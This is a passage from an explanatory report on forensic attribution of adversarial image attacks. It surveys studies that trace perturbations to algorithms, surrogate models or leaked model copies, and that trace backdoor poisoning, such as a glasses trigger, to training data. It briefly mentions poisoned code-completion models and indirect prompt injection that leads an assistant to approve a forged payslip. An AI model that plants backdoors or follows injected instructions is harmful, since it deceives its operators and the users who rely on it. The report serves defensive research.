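|---|---|---|---|---|---|
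| All L2 | AlexNet | 70% | 62% | 48% | 97% |
| All L2 | VGG16 | 70% | 30% | 83% | 97% |
| All L2 | ResNet50 | 78% | 57% | 78% | 99% |
| C&W L2, others L∞ | AlexNet | 58% | 48% | 38% | 87% |
| C&W L2, others L∞ | VGG16 | 50% | 60% | 10% | 79% |
| C&W L2, others L∞ | ResNet50 | 56% | 16% | 75% | 77% |

Much of the success comes from recognizing FGSM images. In the L2 comparison, accuracy on the C&W and DeepFool images together was 55% to 68%, while random guessing between those two would have scored 50%. This fits the way the two algorithms work, since both look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

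Taking the most frequent answer over the bank's forty photographs can make up for low accuracy on single images, but only if the classifier recognises each algorithm often enough. If it named the right algorithm 56% of the time and its errors were independent and evenly split between the other two, the most frequent answer would be right about 99% of the time. On ResNet50, overall accuracy was 56%, but the classifier recognised only 16% of the C&W images, so a vote over forty of those would almost certainly name the wrong algorithm. An analyst therefore needs to know the error rate for each algorithm, not only the average.

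On MNIST the pattern was reversed, with accuracy of 66% to 78% in the L2 comparison and 99% to 100% in the other. Dotter and colleagues left the discrepancy for future work. One plausible explanation is that most of a digit image is plain background, where an attack that changes every pixel by the same amount is easy to detect. If so, the CIFAR-10 results are a better guide to what the bank could expect from photographs of faces.

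Dotter and colleagues also tried to identify which of the three architectures an attacker had used. Their best results on CIFAR-10 ranged from 50% for C&W to 83% for the L∞ version of FGSM, and those on MNIST ranged from 84% to 100%. They doubted that this would work in practice, because an attacker can prepare one image against several models at once and mix the models' traces. An attacker who obtained the attribution classifier could also design images to fool it.

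The attack's settings were the hardest to recover. The classifier had to choose among three values of a setting, such as the strength of FGSM or how far DeepFool overshoots the boundary, so chance accuracy was again 33%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| C&W L2 | 50–68% | 46–57% |
| DeepFool L2 | 32–33% | 49% |
| DeepFool L∞ | 28–36% | 91–100% |
| FGSM L2 | 48–53% | 42–88% |
| FGSM L∞ | 67–70% | 32% |

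The classifier failed to identify either version of DeepFool on CIFAR-10, or the L∞ version of FGSM on MNIST. Telling the L2 and L∞ versions of an attack apart was easier, with a chance rate of 50%. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy at this was 60% for DeepFool and 70% to 90% for FGSM. On MNIST, it was at least 99% for both attacks.

Dotter and colleagues could not rule out that their classifier had learned only the size of the perturbation, which an attacker could easily change. They tried to check by comparing images with perturbations of similar size, but the groups were too unbalanced to support a conclusion.

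### Bringing out the marks before classifying

The perturbation is faint compared with the picture, so a classifier may learn features of faces and backgrounds instead. *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Goebel, Bunk and colleagues, 2021) uses two techniques from image forensics to suppress the picture.

One is a Laplacian filter, which replaces each pixel with the sum of its eight neighbours minus eight times its own value. The result is close to zero in a smooth area, such as a plain wall, and further from zero where a pixel differs from its surroundings.

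The other is a co-occurrence matrix, a 256 × 256 table of how often brightness i appears next to brightness j. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so most of the counts lie near the diagonal, where i and j are almost equal. Adversarial noise makes neighbours less alike and spreads the counts away from the diagonal. Goebel and colleagues made one table for horizontal pairs and one for vertical pairs in each of the three colour channels, and gave all six to a neural network.

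The researchers attacked VGG16 and ResNet50 with FGSM and PGD, then trained the network to sort images into 13 classes, one for unaltered images and one for each of twelve combinations of model, algorithm and settings. The scores below are mean average precision, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Image without preprocessing | Laplacian | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered or attacked | 0.921 | 0.955 | 0.970 |
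| Unaltered, FGSM or PGD | 0.919 | 0.961 | 0.978 |
| Unaltered, made on ResNet50 or made on VGG16 | 0.925 | 0.834 | 0.865 |
| All 13 classes | 0.928 | 0.766 | 0.835 |

Preprocessing helped identify the attack algorithm but made the attacked model harder to identify. With co-occurrence matrices, the network attributed 75% of the weakest FGSM attacks on VGG16 to ResNet50. A co-occurrence matrix discards each pixel's position, and the model may mainly affect where the changes fall.

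Goebel and colleagues also estimated the attack's settings, including values left out of the training data. For the number of PGD steps (8, 12 or 16), the typical error (root mean square error) was 3.42 to 4.17 steps. If the test images were evenly divided among the three values, always guessing 12 would have given a lower error, 3.27. The estimates of step size were better than a constant guess. On a scale of 1 to 3, their error was 0.47 to 0.68, compared with 0.82 for always guessing 2.

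### Estimating the perturbation first

A more direct approach is to reconstruct the original image, subtract it from the altered one, and classify the difference. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, did this with two networks trained together. One restores the image, and the other identifies the attack from the altered image and the difference. Training favors restored images that are close to the original pixel by pixel, that an ordinary classifier labels the same way as the original, and that leave a difference useful for identifying the attack.

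The candidates were PGD, DeepFool, the L2 and L∞ versions of C&W, an adversarial patch (an attack confined to a small square of the image), and no attack at all. A classifier given only the finished CIFAR-10 image was right 57.5% of the time and wrongly reported an attack on 88% of the clean images. Adding the estimated perturbation raised accuracy to 94.2%, the same as with the true perturbation, and eliminated the false alarms.

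Souri and colleagues then tested the method on Tiny ImageNet, which has larger and more varied pictures in 200 classes. Accuracy with the estimate was lower, at 85.5%. The method still recognised PGD and patch attacks almost perfectly, but identified only 66% of the L2 and 58% of the L∞ C&W attacks.

In DARPA-funded research, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023, *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*) found that a much simpler estimate of the perturbation can work. They compressed each altered image with JPEG and subtracted the compressed version from the altered image. JPEG discards fine detail, including much of the perturbation, so the difference roughly shows what the attacker added.

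Their 17 classes combined five attacks with different strengths. The attacks were FGSM, two versions of PGD, a patch, and Square, which tries random changes and doesn't need access to the model's gradient. The table compares their results with those of Souri and colleagues.

| Experiment | Number of classes | Finished image only | With estimated perturbation | With true perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
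| Souri and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 57.5% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Souri and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 6 | 59.4% | 85.5% | 95.7% |
| Nicholson and Emanuele | 17 | 54.8% | 85.1% | 99.4% |

The right-hand column is the strongest evidence that algorithms leave distinct marks. Nicholson and Emanuele had thought different algorithms might arrive at the same perturbation, but on these images the algorithms mostly did not. However, an investigator will seldom have the true perturbation, because that requires the original image. The bank might sometimes find the original through a reverse image search if the attacker altered a portrait from a public website.

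The estimate works less well on subtle attacks. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four weaker versions of PGD, accuracy with the JPEG estimate fell from 85% to 72%, while accuracy with the true perturbation fell only to 97%. They also checked for shortcuts and found that the attacks did not form obvious clusters by image quality, although this did not rule out image quality as a clue. The algorithms did not produce distinct patterns of wrong labels either. PGD and Square usually pushed a given kind of image towards the same wrong label, so the label seems to depend much more on the model under attack than on the algorithm.

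JPEG compression can also destroy evidence. If the bank's website compresses every upload and discards the original, the compression may remove part of the mark before an analyst sees the image.

With funding from RED, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) showed in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* that recovering a useful perturbation is harder than cleaning up an image. They first trained a network only to restore each pixel as accurately as possible. The restored images looked close to the originals, but part of the attack remained, and the attacked model gave them the same label as the originals only 43% of the time. When the team also trained the network to restore the model's labels, agreement rose to 86%, even though the average pixel error was larger.

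They tested an attacker who knew about the restoration network and designed images to survive it, and agreement fell to 36%. Nicholson and Emanuele did not test such attackers, so their 85% applies to people who don't try to hide their method. Attackers who take precautions against forensic analysis are probably among those the bank would most like to identify.

Gong and colleagues only briefly explored identifying the attack method. They compared the estimated perturbation from a PGD attack on AlexNet, which was not among their reference models, with those of known attacks. The closest match was PGD on VGG19, the reference model whose design is most like AlexNet's. This single example suggests that a method could match a new attack to similar known ones, but it doesn't provide an error rate.

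### Recovering algorithm, model and settings together

A classifier with a separate class for every combination soon becomes unwieldy. Three algorithms, five models and 20 settings make 300 classes, and five algorithms and eight models would make 800. In *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2023) therefore split the problem into three linked tasks. DARPA's idea had spread to China, where the team worked in Nanjing with government funding and quoted the aims of RED as its own.

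The first experiment used a conventional classifier on attacks by FGSM, PGD and C&W against five models. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the classifier identified the combination of algorithm and model 96% or 98% of the time (the paper gives both figures). When it also had to name the setting, average accuracy fell to 61%, with 94% for FGSM, 63% for PGD and 26% for C&W. Guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time, so even the C&W result carries some information, although the classifier was wrong on about three in four of those attacks.

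Their multi-task system has two parts that extract features. One learns to isolate the perturbation by training on pairs of clean and altered images, and the other works from altered images alone. The system uses the combined features to identify the algorithm and the model, and to estimate the setting as a number. It passes the predicted algorithm to the part that estimates the setting, because a number such as 20 means different things for FGSM and C&W. During training, it adjusts the weight of each task according to how uncertain that task is.

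| ImageNet results | Algorithm | Model | Typical error in the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of Dotter and colleagues, retrained | 88.5% | 83.2% | 12.97 |
| Separate large network for each task | 98.7% | 94.7% | 7.33 |
| Multi-task system | 99.8% | 97.8% | 6.79 |

The settings ran from 10 to 200 brightness levels for FGSM and PGD and from 5 to 100 for C&W's confidence. Estimates with an error of about 7 can therefore distinguish weak attacks from strong ones but cannot give the exact value. When Guo and colleagues mixed in clean images, as an imperfect detector would, the system still identified the algorithm 99.8% of the time and the model 96.4%.

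The first row of the table shows that much of the apparent progress since 2021 comes from an easier test. The network design that had scored 50% to 78% on CIFAR-10 reached 88.5% here, but the images were larger, PGD had replaced DeepFool, which is harder to identify, and many of the attacks were very large. A change of 200 levels out of 255 can turn a black pixel nearly white, which a person would notice. Nicholson and Emanuele used L∞ limits of only 1 to 8 levels. The near-perfect scores of Guo and colleagues may not carry over to invisible attacks.

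Dotter and colleagues could not recover the strength of L∞ FGSM attacks on MNIST at all, but the conventional classifier of Guo and colleagues correctly identified the algorithm, the model and which of 20 strengths was used for 99% of such attacks. The images evidently contained information about the strength that the earlier classifier had failed to learn. One classifier's failure to recover an attack's properties is therefore weak evidence that the attack left no trace of them.

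### What the surrogate model might give away

When an attacker prepares an image on a surrogate model, the marks come from the surrogate and the target plays no part in making them. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, set out to recover the surrogate's design in more detail than earlier work. They built 135 image classifiers from every combination of:

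- five architectures
- three kernel sizes (the width of the patch of pixels that each filter covers)
- three activation functions (the simple functions that shape the signals between layers)
- three levels of sparsity (the share of the model's weights that its designer has set to zero)

They attacked these models with seven methods, some using the model's gradient and others only its answers. They then trained a network on the resulting images, and it could recover details of the design, including when an attacker made the image on one model and used it against another.

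This seems to conflict with the theoretical results of Choi and colleagues, but the tasks are very different. Yao and colleagues chose between a few known designs for the surrogate, such as ResNet. Choi and colleagues tried the much harder task of estimating the surrogate's numerical weights, and their method struggled to recover an attacker's knowledge even of simple models.

The surrogate's design would matter most to the bank if it pointed to a leak. Suppose the bank's model uses a rare activation function that the bank has never disclosed, and the forty photographs carry traces of it. The attacker may have obtained the design, or may have adjusted the photographs by repeatedly querying the bank's own model, which would leave the same kind of trace without a leak. If the logs contain no run of near-identical uploads, a leak becomes more likely. If the surrogate is an ordinary ResNet50,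 which anyone can download, the bank learns very little from its design.

### From an algorithm to an attacker

*Reverse Engineering of Deceptions on Machine- and Human-Centric Attacks* (Yao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists the adversary's identity among the things this research seeks to infer. The experiments described here could not test whether this is possible, because the researchers produced every attack themselves and labelled the attacks by algorithm, model and settings. Testing whether an altered image can identify a person or group would require attacks by many people, each free to choose and adapt their own tools.

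Suppose an analyst is certain that the attacker made the bank's photographs with PGD on ResNet50. This hardly changes the bank's estimate of the threat, because anyone could have used a public library to do it. Goebel and colleagues list four that supply attacks like FGSM and PGD: Advertorch, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, Foolbox and CleverHans. The bank could still use the finding to train its model on similar attacks.

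The accuracy figures also depend on a short list of candidate algorithms. Most of these classifiers must choose from that list, so they would assign a bespoke attack to one of the listed algorithms with apparent confidence, even though it matches none of them. Dotter and colleagues and Nicholson and Emanuele acknowledged the problem of unknown attacks and left it to future work. Unknown attacks were the most interesting case for DARPA's purposes, because an unfamiliar tool was supposed to indicate a skilled and well-resourced adversary.

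These experiments are also limited to images and to algorithms that were well known by the early 2020s. The subtraction method does not transfer easily to manipulative prompts, because an attacker may write a prompt from scratch, leaving no harmless original to compare it with.

The settings could be the most useful clue to an individual attacker, but they are also what the experiments recover least reliably. Thousands of people use PGD, but few would choose a limit of 7 levels, a step of 0.3 and 37 repetitions. If those values turned up in attacks on two banks, they would suggest a shared operator or at least a shared script, much as a repeated phishing lure links network intrusions.

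## Experiments that trace an attack to a model copy or to tampered data

A supplier can prepare its models so that attacks are easier to trace. Suppose the bank and nine other companies license their face-matching model from the same supplier. A photograph that fools one of ten identical copies will fool them all, and nothing in it will show which copy the attacker practised on. If the supplier makes each copy slightly different, the photograph may carry traces of the one the attacker used.

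Cryptographers call this traitor tracing. *Sitatapatra* (2019) describes an early version for machine learning, which built a different secret into each model to stop an attack on one from working on the others. Its developers noticed that the defence's alarms often revealed which model the attacker had used. Zhang, Tann and Chang (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users*, set out the arrangement that later experiments adopted, in which a seller gives each buyer a different copy of a model that the buyer can query but not inspect.

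### A trap inside each copy

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, built each copy from two networks:

Mᵢ(x) = C(x) + α · Tᵢ(x)

C is an ordinary classifier, the same in every copy. Tᵢ is a second network, called a tracer, that differs from copy to copy, and α sets how much the tracer influences the copy's output. Fang and colleagues trained the tracer to be overly sensitive to tiny changes in the image. An attacker looking for the smallest change that makes the copy classify an image differently will therefore tend to find one that works mainly by changing the tracer's output.

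All the tracers come from one trained network, and each copy connects its outputs to the labels in a different order. Suppose there are four labels, A to D, and an attacker has altered an image of A so that the model answers B. The altered image makes the tracer network's four outputs −0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Copy 1 assigns these to A, B, C and D in order, so B's score minus A's is 1.7. Copy 2 starts from the second output, giving A 0.9 and B 0.1, a difference of −0.8. Copy 3 starts from the third, giving A 0.1 and B 0, a difference of −0.1. The investigator runs the image through every tracer and picks the copy with the largest difference, here copy 1.

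The main tests used five copies and three image collections: CIFAR-10, traffic signs and a reduced version of ImageNet. Fang and colleagues ran four attacks that need only the copy's final answer, and traced 1,000 successful attack images for each combination of attack, model and collection. Each trace used a single image. With α at 0.15, the method identified the right copy 90.2% to 98.0% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and the tracers reduced ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. When they replaced the trained tracers with random ones, tracing accuracy fell to between 15% and 33%. With ten copies of one type of network, the method identified the right copy 94% to 99% of the time.

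These averages include many images that would not have harmed any other customer. In one test, 892 of the 1,000 images failed to fool the other copies, and the method traced all of them. It traced 81 (75%) of the 108 that transferred, meaning they fooled other copies too. A different attack in the same test produced 342 images that transferred, and the method traced 94% of those. The bank would investigate photographs that had already fooled its own copy, so the figures for transferred images apply if the attack came from another customer's copy.

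The number of labels also limits the number of copies. With K labels, reordering the outputs gives at most K(K − 1) sufficiently different copies, which is 9,900 for a model with 100 labels but only two for a model that answers "match" or "no match". Fang and colleagues avoided this limit by scrambling blocks of the image differently for each tracer, which worked about as well in their tests. Accuracy still declines as copies are added, because each new copy is another that could wrongly score highest.

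### Pixels that a copy ignores

Cheng, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example*, mark each copy of a model with a random mask. Hu, Cheng and Dou (2024), in *Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example*, explain that each copy sets a different secret selection of pixels to zero before it processes an image. Changing those pixels does not help the attacker, so the attack algorithm tends to leave them almost unchanged.

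An investigator who has the original image can subtract it from the attacked image to find how much the attacker changed each pixel. Suppose copy 1 ignores the first and fourth pixels of a four-pixel image, copy 2 ignores the second and third, and the attacker changed the four pixels by 0, 6, 5 and 1. The average change over the ignored pixels is 0.5 for copy 1 and 5.5 for copy 2, so copy 1 is the likely source.

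Cheng and colleagues also developed a version that doesn't need the original photograph, which would suit a bank that receives only the altered one. The code for *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* includes a demonstration that uses 50 copies and one adversarial example per trace, and keeps only examples that fool at least two copies. The supplier saves computing time by retraining only the first layers of the network for each customer and sharing the rest across all copies.

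Hu and colleagues tested their own variant on ten model copies, each with a mask that blocked about half the pixels. Using one altered image and its original, they identified a lone attacker's copy 91% to 97% of the time, counting only altered images that also fooled another copy. The masks reduced one network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 91% to 81%. In the other three tests, accuracy fell by about two to four percentage points.

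### Collusion between customers

Two customers who pool their copies can make an attack harder to trace. *Adaptive Attractors* (2023) distinguishes this collusion from a replication attack, in which an attacker prepares an image on a single copy to use against the victim's. When Fang and colleagues designed images to fool two copies at once, the tracers' effects partly cancelled out and tracing accuracy dropped from 98% to 50%.

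They restored it to 97.5% by giving each copy its own main classifier, trained so that its gradient pointed in a different direction from the others'. An image that fooled the two colluders' copies was then less likely to fool anyone else's. They tested this repair on only one combination of network, image collection and attack, and it requires training a main classifier for each copy instead of one for everybody.

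Hu and colleagues used the masks to identify attackers who collude. If two attackers average their altered images, only the pixels that both copies ignore stay almost unchanged, so the supplier chooses masks whose overlap is different for every pair of customers. With ten copies, and therefore 45 possible pairs, the method identified both colluders in 56% to 85% of cases, depending on the network, images and attack. Accuracy improved when the investigators had more images and worsened when a third attacker joined. The investigators also had to know how many colluders there were, which a real investigator probably would not.

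### From a copy to a culprit

Even a perfect trace identifies only a copy of the model. The supplier's sales records can link that copy to a customer, and the customer's query logs and account records may link it to a person. Cheng and colleagues aptly describe their target as the first compromised copy, since the customer who holds it may also be a victim.

The trace for the bank's forty photographs might lead to a travel agency. One of the agency's employees may have made them, or an intruder may have taken over its systems. If the agency lets the public upload passport photographs, anyone could have practised on its copy of the model through the website. A careful attacker has good reason to do this, because the supplier's tracing system would then lead investigators to the agency instead of the attacker.

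In Fang and colleagues' design, each copy of the model adds the output of a separate network, the tracer, to the classifier's output. A thief who has the model file and can see inside it could remove the tracer and attack the classifier alone. The experiments assume that customers can only send queries.

An attacker who trains a surrogate on public data may never use any of the customers' copies. Both methods pick the best match from a list of customers, and neither formula allows for "none of these". If half of all attacks come from surrogates trained without a copy, and a method that always picks a customer identifies the right one in 95% of the other attacks, it will be right in only 47.5% of all attacks.

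The supplier could refuse to accuse anyone unless one copy's score clearly stood out. This looks feasible with Fang and colleagues' method, because the scores of copies used in an attack overlapped very little with those of other copies. But the researchers did not test images made on outside surrogates, so the supplier would have to find out how often such images produce a convincing score by chance.

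### Working back to poisoned training data

The bank's attacker might have acted before the supplier finished training the model, by slipping doctored portraits into the training data. These portraits could have taught the model to accept anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses. This kind of poisoning creates a backdoor, and the glasses are its trigger.

*Traceback of Data Poisoning Attacks in Neural Networks* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to trace one misclassified image back to the training examples responsible. The investigator needs the model, its full training data, the image and the wrong answer, but does not need to know what kind of poisoning took place.

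The method looks for groups of examples because a single poisoned example usually has little effect. For each training example, it calculates how the model's last-layer weights would shift if the model had to forget that example, which means giving every label equal probability for it. Poisoned examples tend to shift the weights in similar ways. A standard clustering algorithm then uses these shifts to divide the examples into two groups.

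Next, the investigator tests whether the attack still works without one of the groups. Retraining the model from scratch would be slow, so Shan and colleagues adjust the existing model until it gives equal probabilities for everything in that group, while still answering correctly on the rest. They call this functional unlearning. They discard the group as innocent if

ℓ(F(xₐ), yₐ) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(xₐ), yₐ)

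F is the original model, F⁻ is the model after unlearning, xₐ is the misclassified image and yₐ is the wrong label. The loss ℓ is low when the model's confidence in the wrong label is high. If the condition holds, that confidence is at least as high without the group, so the group did not cause the misclassification.

In one CIFAR-10 test, the average loss started at 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 91% for the wrong label. Unlearning an innocent group of training data lowered the loss to 0.02 (about 98%), while unlearning a poisoned group raised it to 6.91 (about 0.1%). The investigator discards the innocent group, splits the remaining data again, and repeats the test until there is nothing left to discard.

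Shan and colleagues tried six attacks. In the last three, the attacker altered the training examples but could not change their labels, which makes the poisoned examples harder to separate from clean ones.

| Attack | Training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (a yellow square as trigger) | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | 99.1–99.5% | 98.9–99.1% |
| Trojan (an optimised patch as trigger) | Faces | 99.8% | 99.9% |
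| Physical backdoor (glasses as trigger) | Faces | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Bullseye Polytope (no trigger) | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | 98.4–99.3% | 96.8–97.4% |
| Witches' Brew (no trigger) | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | 99.1–99.7% | 96.8–97.9% |
| Malware backdoor | Program files | 99.2% | 98.2% |

Precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method flagged. In the BadNet test on CIFAR-10, 5,000 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned. The method would have found about 4,945 of them and wrongly flagged about 25 clean ones. One or two flagged images are therefore not enough to accuse a supplier of training data.

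The method also held up against attackers who knew how it worked. When they made Trojan poison look more like innocent data, the method's precision fell from 99.5% to 95.9%, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28% because the disguise interfered with the pattern the model had to learn.

The same procedure can help distinguish poisoning from evasion. If unlearning each of the first two groups in turn disrupts the mistake, the investigator can discard neither group, and Shan and colleagues conclude that poisoning did not cause the mistake. They tested 2,000 evasion attacks and 500 ordinary errors this way and attributed none of them to poisoning. For the bank's forty photographs, this would be a useful way to rule out tampered training data, if the supplier agreed to run the test.

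### From bad data to its source

This search produces a set of training examples. To trace the tampering further, the investigator needs records of where each example came from and which systems it passed through. If the flagged portraits all came from one data vendor, the vendor becomes a suspect. If they came from several vendors but passed through the same server, someone may have breached the server.

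Several vendors could also have colluded. Dividing the poison between them would not necessarily hide it, because the method looks for examples with a shared effect, but the records would not show who organised the scheme. The records may also be false. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker might design a misclassified input so that the search leads to an innocent vendor's data. They did not test how hard this would be, and they recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone takes lasting action.

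More recent work extends this kind of tracing to federated learning, where participants train a shared model on data they keep to themselves, so there is no central collection to search. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) instead trace the misclassification to particular participants. This brings an investigator closer to an operator, although a participant may be a hijacked device. The 2024 preprint of the same work reports accurate tracing even against attackers who adapted to the method. It leaves strategically crafted misclassified inputs, the problem behind Shan and colleagues' warning, to future research.

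*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool that traces an unsafe suggestion from a code-completion model to the poisoned samples that caused it. Attackers who knew how the tool worked padded their malicious functions with irrelevant code, or added comments to mislead the language model that checked for unsafe patterns. CodeTracer still performed well, while the methods it was compared with failed completely.

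In indirect prompt injection, the tampered text is in the material a language model reads while answering, and the model's training data may be clean. *TracLLM* (2025) starts with a wrong answer and searches that material for the passages that caused it. If the bank's document-checking assistant approved a forged payslip because of instructions hidden in the file, such a tool could find them. The bank would still have to work out who wrote them and whether the customer who uploaded the file knew they were there.

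## Telling an unfamiliar tool from a known one

A classifier trained only on FGSM, PGD and C&W will label any altered photograph as one of those three, even if the photograph was made with an algorithm built just for the bank's model. Dotter and colleagues left out an "unknown" class because they first wanted to know whether algorithms leave any mark.

The classifier's confidence doesn't reliably warn of an unfamiliar tool either. The classifier gives each known tool a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the scores are 2.0 for FGSM, 1.0 for PGD and 0.1 for C&W, the probabilities are 66%, 24% and 10%. For a photograph that resembles none of the three, the scores might be −8.0, −9.0 and −9.9. The probabilities would be the same, because the conversion uses only the differences between scores.

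### Classifiers that can decline to answer

Open-set recognition names familiar things and sets unfamiliar ones aside. The simplest method is a threshold. *IncreFA* (2026), a system for tracing AI-generated images to the model that made them, treats the source as unseen if the highest probability falls below a set value. A higher threshold catches more unseen sources but also sets aside more known ones. A threshold of 90% would set aside the photograph above, but it would miss a new attack whose scores strongly favoured one name. OpenMax, introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), also measures how far the network's internal response to an input is from its usual responses to each known class, so it can reject some inputs that an ordinary classifier would name with confidence.

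Much of the recent testing has used AI-generated images. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) trained a classifier on images from 17 generators and tested it with 10 others, repeating this for five random splits. The classifier averaged 0.875 on a score that combines naming known generators and rejecting unseen ones, where 1 is perfect. It did worst on generators made by further training a known one, which it misidentified with high confidence as closely related known generators. Many bespoke attacks would probably be similar adaptations of known ones. A heavily modified PGD may still leave much of PGD's pattern, so a classifier could easily label it PGD.

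Detecting an unfamiliar attack is easier than identifying it. Moayeri and Feizi (2021), in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*, found that their detectors generalised well to types of attack missing from the training data. But their classifier, trained on 25 examples of each of eight attack types, identified the right type just over 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

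Even a correct answer of "unknown" means only that the attack is not on the classifier's list. For this reason, *Proto-LeakNet* (2025), another study of generated images, calls its method rejection rather than attribution. The lists are also short, so most published attacks would be unknown to the classifiers that name algorithms. Moayeri and Feizi's classifier covers eight attacks and the others cover fewer, while *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) summarises a benchmark of 102.

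### The closest precedent, in malware

In *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026) used about 3,600 malware samples that analysts had already linked to 12 groups. They trained separate classifiers for each group to detect only whether a sample belongs to that group. They then ordered the classifiers by reliability and accepted the first positive result. If every result is negative, the system abstains from naming a group.

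The order matters because some groups have few samples, one of them only 32. A poor classifier trained on so few samples might give high scores to almost everything. If the system took the highest score, it could choose that classifier's result over a more accurate one.

To test the system on unseen groups, Williams and colleagues removed each of the 12 groups in turn from the training data but kept its samples in the test data. They compared two versions of the system with an ordinary classifier that must always choose a group. The strict version used only classifiers tuned to avoid wrong attributions, and the broad version added others tuned to attribute more samples.

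| Average over 12 tests | Must always choose | Broad version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from known groups that it named | 100% | 93% | 78% |
| Samples from the unseen group on which it abstained | 0% | 45% | 88% |
| Precision (how often a named group was right) | 78% | 87% | 96% |

Performance on some groups was far worse than the averages. The broad version never abstained on samples from Equation, the group probably linked to the US National Security Agency, while the strict version abstained on 99% of them. With the Gorgon Group, even the strict version abstained on only 53% and attributed many of the rest to APT28. A defender who trusted those attributions would have blamed the wrong country. Williams and colleagues point out that MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue describes Gorgon as suspected to be based in Pakistan and APT28 as suspected to be Russian.

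In a harder test, 87% of the samples came from 60 unseen groups. The strict version abstained on 94% of these and named a group for 70% of the samples from known groups. The paper reports 92% precision and 95% accuracy on the samples it classified, but the other figures suggest that an analyst should trust the names less than that. Out of 1,000 samples, 870 would come from unseen groups, and the system would wrongly name a group for about 52 of them. It would also name a group for 91 of the 130 samples from known groups and get about 90 right, so about 63% of the 143 names would be correct. The reported accuracy appears to count correct abstentions as successes, since including them gives almost exactly 95%.

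Still, only one of the 17 earlier approaches in the paper's comparison had been tested on unseen groups.

### What malware has that a perturbation lacks

A malicious program reflects many of its makers' choices. Groups reuse code, tools and naming habits from one campaign to the next, which creates patterns a classifier can learn. Williams and colleagues got their best results from the text strings inside the files. Other studies they review used the modules a program loads, the structure of its code, its network activity and the registry keys it changes.

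A perturbation is a grid of small numbers. The attacker doesn't type the numbers, which are largely determined by the algorithm, its settings, the surrogate model and the original photograph. A perturbation contains no function names or error messages, and it doesn't need to contact a server because the attack is complete once the model produces a wrong output for the photograph. The image file may carry metadata, such as the name of an editing program, but the attacker can delete that without affecting the attack.

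The malware researchers also had labels, because analysts had spent years linking samples to named groups. Nobody has a comparable collection of attacks on models. Even with one, the bank would have a different question to answer, because the malware system is built to recognise groups. It can abstain on a sample from an unseen group that used an ordinary tool, so abstaining does not mean that anyone built the sample for a particular target.

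### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose a bank records 1,000 attacks, of which 10 are bespoke. Its detector catches 80% of bespoke attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore finds 8 of the 10 but also flags about 50 of the other 990, so only about 14% of its alarms are correct.

The table compares this detector with two better ones, and with the malware system if the bank treated every abstention as an alarm. The malware system was not designed for this use, so its rows only illustrate what similar error rates would mean.

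| Detector | Bespoke attacks caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 990 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 5% | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| Malware system, strict version | 9 | 218 | 4% |
| Malware system, broad version | 4 or 5 | 69 | 6% |

Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, while catching every bespoke attack barely helps. The strict malware system does badly because it abstains on 22% of samples from known groups. It abstains whenever the evidence is weak, whether the sample is new or just hard to read. This makes the names it gives more reliable, but it also makes an abstention a poor sign of novelty.

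An alarm still raises the chance that an attack is bespoke from 1% to 14%, which may justify an hour of an analyst's time but not a report to the board that a state is attacking the bank.

### Ordinary reasons for an unfamiliar mark

The 5% in the example is invented, and the real rate could be much higher, because there are many ways for a public tool to leave a mark that a classifier does not recognise.

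Someone who downloads a known tool such as PGD and runs it at an unusual strength could easily seem to have written a new one. Yao and colleagues trained a network to infer the surrogate model's design from PGD perturbations of one strength. It was less accurate on other strengths, especially distant ones. A network trained on one attack algorithm also worked better on similar algorithms than on different ones. The surrogate's design was hardest to infer from Square, which searches at random, and training on a mixture of four other attacks did not help. These tests concerned the surrogate's design, but they show that what a classifier learns from one configuration of a public tool may not apply to another.

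Two implementations of the same algorithm may also differ. *AttackBench* (2024), the benchmark of 102 attacks, found coding errors in several public libraries, and default settings that differed from those in the original code. The same attack's performance varied significantly between libraries. Code that searches differently will probably also leave a different pattern, though the benchmark did not examine this. A classifier trained on one library's PGD might not recognise another's.

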